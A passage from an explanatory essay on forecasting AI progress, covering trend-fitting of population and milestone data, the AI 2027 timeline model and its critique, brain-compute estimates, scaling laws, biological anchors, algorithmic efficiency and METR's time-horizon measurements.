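| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

This forecast was respectable for forty years, and in 1975 it was even too low. In October 2026, about five weeks before the date, the world has a little over eight billion people. The percentage growth rate started to fall in the late 1960s, a few years after the paper appeared. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have children. No one could have predicted this from two thousand years of population figures.

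Modis's population curves show how much the choice of data matters. An S-curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 stays below ten billion until at least 2100, while one fitted to the two thousand years up to 2000 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He also writes that the population had reached 23 per cent of that ceiling, but six billion people is only about a third of one per cent of 1.75 trillion, so one of the figures must be wrong. He reports simulations that give the ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent in either direction. Von Foerster's formula for the same series has no finite ceiling.

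Kurzweil also applied curves to history as a whole, using lists of milestones that included one compiled by Modis. In 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev reanalysed a series of this kind in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The series runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and the time between milestones shrinks along the way. Korotayev found that the rate of milestones closely follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave about 2027. Korotayev does not expect progress to explode on either date, and thinks it more likely that the pace of change will start to slow around then.

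The close fit is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that history has no acceleration at all, but that people remember recent events in more detail. A writer might list events a few years apart for the last few decades, a few centuries apart for the last few thousand years, and hundreds of millions of years apart for the early Earth. If the gaps are proportional to how long ago the events happened, the number of milestones per year is

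constant / (date of the list − year),

which is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and a date of infinity close to when the author wrote the list. Real acceleration would produce the same pattern, so the fit can't distinguish between the two. Population figures don't have this problem, because nobody chooses which people to count.

Modis rejects the singularity that Kurzweil inferred from these lists. He calculates that if milestones kept following an exponential curve, 2025 alone would contain more of them than the entire twentieth century. In 2012 he judged that the milestones were already overdue, and 2025 did not bring a century's worth of events comparable to nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure.

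Modis also objects to how Kurzweil draws and tests his curves. Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential, where growth suddenly becomes steep. An exponential has no such point, and the apparent knee moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. Kurzweil also relies on high correlations to test his curves, but even two straight lines with very different slopes are perfectly correlated. Using a stricter measure, Modis found that an S-curve fitted US economic output about three times better than Kurzweil's exponential.

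Modis prefers an alternative in which change has followed an S-curve and is now near its fastest, so people born in the baby boom will have seen more change than anyone before or after them. This again places the inflection point at the time of the forecast, as does Korotayev's interpretation.

### The curve in the AI 2027 model

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. A statistical model supported its dates. One version of the model estimated when METR's time horizons would become long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave a roughly 40 per cent chance that the time horizons would grow faster than exponentially.

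In that curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of T₀, the time needed for n doublings is

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches ten times T₀. The forecasters' central estimate for T₀ was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029.

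A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took this model apart in June 2025. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, points out that the date of infinity does not depend on what AI can do today. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, and Lifland put the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work. Counting 2,000 hours to a working year, the central estimates give these arrival times:

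| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

In the model, making today's AI sixty billion times less capable delays the superhuman coder by about eight months. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the model's code, and superhuman coders were still most likely to arrive in mid-2026. The 10 per cent reduction therefore largely determined the result in this part of the model, yet the original version included no uncertainty about it.

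Even the exponential option was not purely exponential, because the model assumed that AI would speed up AI research and applied that effect to every curve. titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that, under that assumption, AI progress should have been about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was between 3 and 30 per cent.

To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 points. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months in the same year. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale. Five reached Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, on dates from mid-2026 to 2035, and one never reached it.

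The forecasters had other reasons besides the fit to expect acceleration. Going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. METR's trend had also steepened since 2024. titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, since many other curves also grow faster than an exponential. The central estimates also implied that an AI's horizon would grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, and he asked what could cause this when the available computing power and training data would hardly change in that time.

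Lifland answered in the comments for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for acceleration and agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent typical runs of the model. Lifland accepted that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's slower alternative less plausible. He wrote that without built-in acceleration, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower but still above 10 per cent. He also defended using judgement where data were missing, because a model limited to well-measured factors would leave out important ones. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, likewise thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

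The forecasters had also modelled scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. When titotal fitted a logistic curve, an ordinary S-curve, to those scores, the estimated ceiling was close to the level AI had already reached. Lifland objected that the fit gave a maximum of 0.5, while the reference solutions that came with the tasks scored 1.0. He was right to reject the fitted ceiling, since people had already beaten it, but the scores also could not confirm the ceiling of 2.0 that he had chosen himself.

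An updated version of the model, which went online shortly before titotal's post, allowed for uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure and moved the median date to 2029 or 2030. The team later replaced the whole model. One member of the AI Futures Project, commenting on its blog, agreed that exponentials are much more common than faster curves but still defended a faster one for METR's trend. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. A significant part of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up AI research before it can do all the coding, a quantity that METR's time horizons don't measure.

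## Does more computing produce more capable machines?

To predict when intelligent machines will arrive from a hardware trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast computing power grows and how much of it intelligence requires. Decades of records show the growth rate. Forecasters usually estimate the requirement from the human brain, the only general intelligence available to study.

### Moravec's retina calculation

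Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job is fairly simple by the brain's standards, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. He reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. At ten images a second, the retina makes 10 million detections a second.
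2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, which left a 200,000-fold gap, or 17.6 doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, the gap would close in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s, and the hardware arrived roughly on time. The record-holding chip of 2023 performed about 10¹⁴ simple calculations a second per $1,000.

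Moravec also had evidence that machines become more capable as computing power grows. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complex grey patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Critics pointed out that AI had achieved little in its first decades, even though computers had improved enormously. Moravec answered that this improvement had not reached AI researchers. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but funding fell and research groups multiplied, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. AI began to progress again when the computing power available to its programs started to rise.

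Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

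But nobody had measured that fraction, and later work on chess programs undermines it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a study which found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz personal computer from 1994. Such a machine runs at about 100 MIPS at most, so by Moravec's reasoning Kasparov would have been using a millionth of his brain.

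### How an uncertain threshold blurs the date

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first estimated the whole brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. His later figure was ten times higher, 10¹⁴. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶.

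*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the most careful attempt at an estimate. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and his preferred method is to count signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimates that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

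Carlsmith also revisited the retina. Besides detecting edges and movement, it performs other tasks, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the estimate by 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

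| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, retina scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, counting connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, counting signals | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. The estimates in the table count slightly different kinds of operation, but this matters little when the estimates span seven powers of ten.

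A simple formula converts this spread into years. If the required computing is uncertain by a factor R, the trend needs log₂(R) doublings to get from the low estimate to the high one. With a doubling time of d,

uncertainty in the date = d × log₂(R).

| Uncertainty in the requirement | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 3.7 years (GPUs, 2015–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 7 years | 12 years |
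| 100-fold | 7 years | 13 years | 25 years |
| 10,000-fold | 13 years | 27 years | 49 years |
| 100-million-fold | 27 years | 53 years | 98 years |

Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000, while Farmer and Lafond's model gave a ten-year forecast of transistor prices a standard error of about two years of progress. Better hardware data would therefore do almost nothing to narrow the range of possible dates. But fast growth makes the threshold matter less, as Kurzweil argued. Training compute that doubles every five months grows 10,000-fold in five and a half years, provided companies can keep paying for it.

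The formula assumes that a machine becomes intelligent once it has enough computing power. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, hundreds of times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody knew how to make it intelligent. Moravec and Kurzweil accepted that hardware needs software, and each gave other reasons to expect that the software would follow. Carlsmith adds that modern AI developers create software by training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself while learning.

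### What extra computing bought in chess

Elo ratings have long been used to measure skill at chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and a player rated 100 points higher should take 64 per cent of the game points. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to 2018. They rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year, although hardware and algorithms were both improving exponentially.

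Felten used this against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines ever faster. If designing machines is like chess, and the yearly gain in intelligence is proportional only to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, then intelligence after time T is roughly proportional to T × log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. He found such diminishing returns "very plausible" for machine design, but acknowledged that nobody knows.

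Readers objected that the straight line comes from the choice of scale. Under the Elo formula, player A's expected share of the points against player B is

10^(A/400) / (10^(A/400) + 10^(B/400)),

where A and B are their ratings. If one calls 10^(rating/400) a player's strength, the same programs improved exponentially, and every prediction about who wins stays the same. Felten replies in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that chess officials chose Elo long before anyone argued about AI, and that the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width on the Elo scale. That makes Elo a natural scale for chess players, but it can't show whether intelligence in general grows linearly or exponentially.

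His point about perfect play holds on any scale. A program that plays a less than optimal move once in every two games plays half its games perfectly. Even if it loses all the others, it scores at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, which puts its rating no more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at around 3600, when the best programs were at 3400 to 3500. More computing can't take a chess program past that ceiling.

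### Five fields where computing grew

Thompson and colleagues measured how computing power affected performance in chess and four other fields. They recorded each system's computing power and performance, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation in performance that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
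| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each field, steady improvement required exponentially more computing. The reasons are clearest in chess and weather forecasting. If a player has ten possible moves each turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving their size in all three dimensions gives eight times as many blocks to calculate.

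Three-day temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA had an average error of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. According to the fitted line, reducing the error by one more degree takes about 1,000 times as much computing. NOAA's computing grew by about 51 per cent a year, and at that rate that increase would take 17 years. If the budget were fixed and chips improved as slowly as GPUs did after 2015, it would take 37 years.

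The percentages in the table's last column can be high even if something other than computing caused part of the improvement, because a line fits well when computing and performance both rise for decades. Weather forecasters, for example, also gained satellites. The 88 per cent for chess doesn't mean that better programs contributed only 12 per cent, as the experiment with the 1994 computer shows. Thompson and colleagues count the new algorithms that programmers needed to exploit faster machines as part of computing's contribution.

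They defend the causal claim with evidence from outside the regressions. Before buying a new computer, NOAA can test its value by running a calculation on the current one for two hours instead of the usual one hour. Organisations also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which they are unlikely to have done if the extra power made no difference. This is convincing evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't confirm the exact percentages.

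The data for protein folding and oil are much weaker. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems, including AlphaFold 2, which owed much of its success to a new design. For oil, they planned to study four companies but could use data from only one, BP. BP's computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that growth should have raised its success rate by about 230 points. They also estimate that drilling got harder, which would have lowered the success rate by 14 points a year, or about 290 points over the same period. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so neither estimate is meaningful on its own.

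Go is the clearest case of a change in method. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, using roughly 7,500 times as much computing as Deep Blue had. But Go programs had also improved sharply after 2006, when programmers adopted a search method that plays out many random continuations of a game. This probably helps explain why computing accounts for only about half the variation in Go programs' performance.

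### Scaling laws in language models

Researchers can study the effect of computing more directly in language models, because they can train many models of different sizes in the same way. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability is always one in ten, the loss is 2.3.

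In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls as a power of training compute:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. The relation held over many powers of ten, provided that the size of the model and the amount of text grew along with the compute. This regularity gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models, since they could predict the loss of a training run before starting it.

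Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in 2022 by adding a floor to the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. In their fit, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor. They also found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher with the same training compute and a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

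These laws predict loss much better than they predict skill. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and almost always added two-digit numbers correctly. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, succeeded only about half the time, and smaller versions mostly failed. The smooth loss curve didn't show where addition would start to work, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is sums.

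Tasks with many steps can also make gradual progress look sudden. If all 20 steps of a task must go right, a system that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

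A machine's usefulness can also jump. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers a machine whose error rate falls exponentially until it drops below the human rate. While people are more accurate, they do the work and the machine adds nothing. Once it overtakes them, most of the possible benefit arrives quickly, and then the gains taper off as errors become rare. Felten saw this as a reason to doubt an explosion. A reader replied that a sudden step from useless to nearly perfect, across many tasks, is close to what people mean by a singularity. Felten's model also leaves out machines that are less accurate than people but much cheaper, which can be useful earlier.

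A model's skill can also improve without a larger training run, for instance when developers teach it to reason through problems before answering. METR concluded in 2026 that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration in the time horizons it measures.

### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that tried to correct the main weakness of Moravec's method. She asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates came from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

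- **A human lifetime.** Training takes as much computing as a brain performs while a person grows up. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years comes to about 10²⁴ operations.
- **Neural networks.** Developers train a model about as powerful as a brain with the methods of 2020, which need far more examples than a child does.
- **The genome.** The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes of information.
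- **Evolution.** Training repeats all the computing done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, about 10⁴¹ operations.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 powers of ten apart, or about 56 doublings, which would take 113 years at one doubling every two years. Cotra weighted the anchors, giving most of the weight to those based on neural networks, and projected when someone could afford the resulting amount of computing. She assumed that chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow, and better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander, reports her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

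Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought the whole method was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date depends on the available hardware, what researchers know about building intelligence, and how much hardware a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot only the available hardware. The amount required keeps falling as knowledge grows, and a figure taken from biology doesn't show the current requirement.

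He compares the method to predicting AI from the brain's power consumption. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would have expected intelligent machines as soon as a computer could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he expects comparing their computation to be worthless too.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms on past cases. If better methods only halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years, then researchers with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. His argument is strong here, because a new method often does something the old one couldn't have done at any affordable cost.

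Yudkowsky is less fair to Moravec, whom he presents as having predicted human-level AI for about 2010. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes Moravec's 1988 prediction that $10 million supercomputers would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and that $1,000 personal computers would reach the same level by 2030.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, defended the focus on hardware in the same discussion. He argued that computing had grown by many powers of ten while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so computing was the input that had changed most. Faster computers also help researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year. She asked whether any amount of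 computing would let chatbots like ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021. He accepted that the method couldn't pinpoint a date and valued it mainly for setting rough bounds. He thought it would be surprising if researchers still couldn't produce intelligence with a training run that used as much computing as evolution did. In August 2022, Cotra brought her median estimate forward to about 2040. She now thought that AI able to speed up AI research might be enough to transform the world, and that such a system might need less training than she had assumed.

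GPT-4, released in 2023, has already provided a test of the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, some 20 times the lifetime figure. GPT-4 was impressive, but it did not transform the world. Cotra had given this anchor little weight, so the result doesn't refute her forecast. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) credits her report with foreseeing both the success of larger models and the AI boom. Her dates depended heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and later measurements suggest that the rate she assumed was far too low.

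### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same performance. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model had fallen 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. He didn't publish a measurement to support this, though he may well know more than outsiders.

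| Source | Gain per year | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold | 2–3 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2.8-fold (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (5 to 14) |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6 months |

Under Cotra's assumption, the computing requirement falls about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. If it halves every eight months, it falls about 500-fold, nearly 100 times as much. Her dates are then about 13 years too late if affordable computing doubles every two years, but only about three years too late if training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year.

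These estimates also allow a rough split of recent progress. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms are equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase, computing accounts for 59 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give for algorithmic progress, computing's share runs from 47 to 72 per cent. Cheaper chips, the only part of this growth that Kurzweil's chart tracks, account for 13 per cent of the combined growth. Larger budgets and longer training runs make up the rest of computing's share.

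In chess, the split between hardware and software progress depends on the level of play used for the comparison. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But software looked much more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old program couldn't make good use of a modern computer. Mark Xu, another participant in the discussion, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which extra computing helps, and that new algorithms matter largely because they extend this range.

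An experiment on language models supports Xu's suggestion. In 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. These improvements, together with results from other studies, explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing. Much of the measured progress in algorithms would therefore have brought little gain on the computers of 2012. If training runs stopped growing, this part of algorithmic progress would stop too, so the 59 per cent probably understates how much AI progress depends on computing.

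## Are measured trends in AI performance a better basis for forecasts?

Forecasters can measure how AI systems' performance has changed over time and extend that trend, without estimating how much computing power intelligence requires. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the trend continues and whether the tests resemble the work the forecast is about. Most forecasts of this kind use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

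### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, METR's measure of ability in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian describe the current procedure, which has five steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, which range from looking up a fact to training a small model. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer.
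2. **Time people.** Software engineers attempt each task, usually about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no usable measurements, so an expert supplied the time.
3. **Run the AI.** Each AI system attempts the tasks by itself, often several times, and the same program scores the results.
4. **Fit a curve.** For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t:

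   ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t.

5. **Find the horizon.** At a 50 per cent success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80 per cent the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b).

If time is measured in minutes, a is 4 and b is 0.7, the 50 per cent horizon is about 52 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon is about 13 minutes.

METR's time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI takes, so a system with a time horizon of four hours may finish in a few minutes. METR also fits its curves without using release dates, which it uses only to place each finished result on its chart. The exponential growth therefore comes from the results and not from the method.

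### How a capability index combines benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks don't record how long their questions take people, so METR's method can't use them. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs only the scores of AI models. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Epoch AI's software looks for the values of C, D and s that best match all the available scores.

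The index can compare a model tested only on an old benchmark with one tested only on a new benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both. Epoch AI can therefore add harder benchmarks when the newest models get nearly everything right on the old ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on recent AI progress, recommends the index for studying trends because it doesn't saturate as single benchmarks do.

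The unit has no natural meaning, however. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and a ten-point gain doesn't show which jobs a model has learned to do. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) adds that the index measures difficulty relative to other language models, so a benchmark counts as hard if language models do badly on it, even if people find it easy. A single score also hides differences between fields. Anthropic's Claude models are better at software engineering than their overall scores suggest, and have usually been worse at mathematics.

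The two measures move together closely enough that some forecasters convert one into the other. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. By that rule, the rise in record scores from 153 to 167 between November 2025 and September 2026 implies that the time horizon doubled about every three and a half months.

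### The original trend and later models

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years. They also warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

Later models allow a test of the original rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Extending that with a doubling time of 207 days gives the forecasts in the third column:

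| Model | Released | Original trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 2.6 hours | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.9 hours | at least 16 hours |

The estimates come from more than one edition of METR's test, so small differences mean little. But the gap widened with almost every model, from a factor of 1.5 to at least 4, which suggests a faster trend rather than one lucky result. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 13 months ahead of the original schedule.

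That figure is very uncertain. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would put the model less than five months ahead of the original trend, and the high end would put it two and a half years ahead. Even the low end is above the forecast of 3.2 hours.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A working month is 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the starting point of 12 hours. The choice of rate moves the forecast date for AI systems reaching month-long tasks by about a year, from spring 2028 at the original pace to spring 2027 at tenfold a year. At the faster pace, measurement error in the starting point alone spreads the date from July 2026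 to August 2027.

The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. Companies could increase spending on this method very quickly while it used a small share of their computing, but they could not sustain that pace once the share became large. Like Moore's 1975 revision of his law, this forecast takes into account what caused the growth.

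### Why METR's tasks ran out

METR can estimate a time horizon precisely only if a system succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures for estimating the upper limit. The interval around the 12-hour estimate therefore extends much further upwards than downwards. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

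The longest tasks in METR's test take people about 30 hours, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Forecasters now have to decide how to treat models that are too capable for the test to measure reliably. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect software companies, follows METR's 16-hour limit and leaves models above it out of its trend line.

That rule keeps bad measurements out of the fit, but if forecasters keep applying it to new releases, their trend line will become too flat. A model that improves quickly is more likely to pass 16 hours and be excluded, while a disappointing model stays in. The study also estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit with 10,000 random selections of models, but it notes that this doesn't cover uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

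Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Four human attempts at a hundred-hour task would take about 400 hours, so fifty such tasks would take ten working years. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty might not rise with length in the same way for longer tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Another range like that could make an AI system's time horizon jump even if its ability had barely changed.

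METR has since proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which concerns the point at which an AI agent starts to cost more than a person. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it provides a lot of information about what AI can do alone but very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers worked with and without AI.

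### The case for trusting the trend

These measurement errors are small compared with the uncertainty in forecasts from computing power. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, which is 3.7 doublings, or a little over a year of growth at tenfold per year. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000. For forecasting software ability over the next year or two, a noisy direct measurement is much more useful than a precise hardware trend with an unknown threshold.

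The growth also doesn't depend much on METR's statistical choices. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each AI system without using human completion times as a unit. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's original estimates.

According to METR's *Featured Research*, a study of nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving found rates of improvement generally similar to the seven-month doubling. This makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to METR's tasks. But systems can improve at the same rate in two fields and be far better in one of them, so the finding doesn't show that a time horizon measured on software tasks also applies to robotics.

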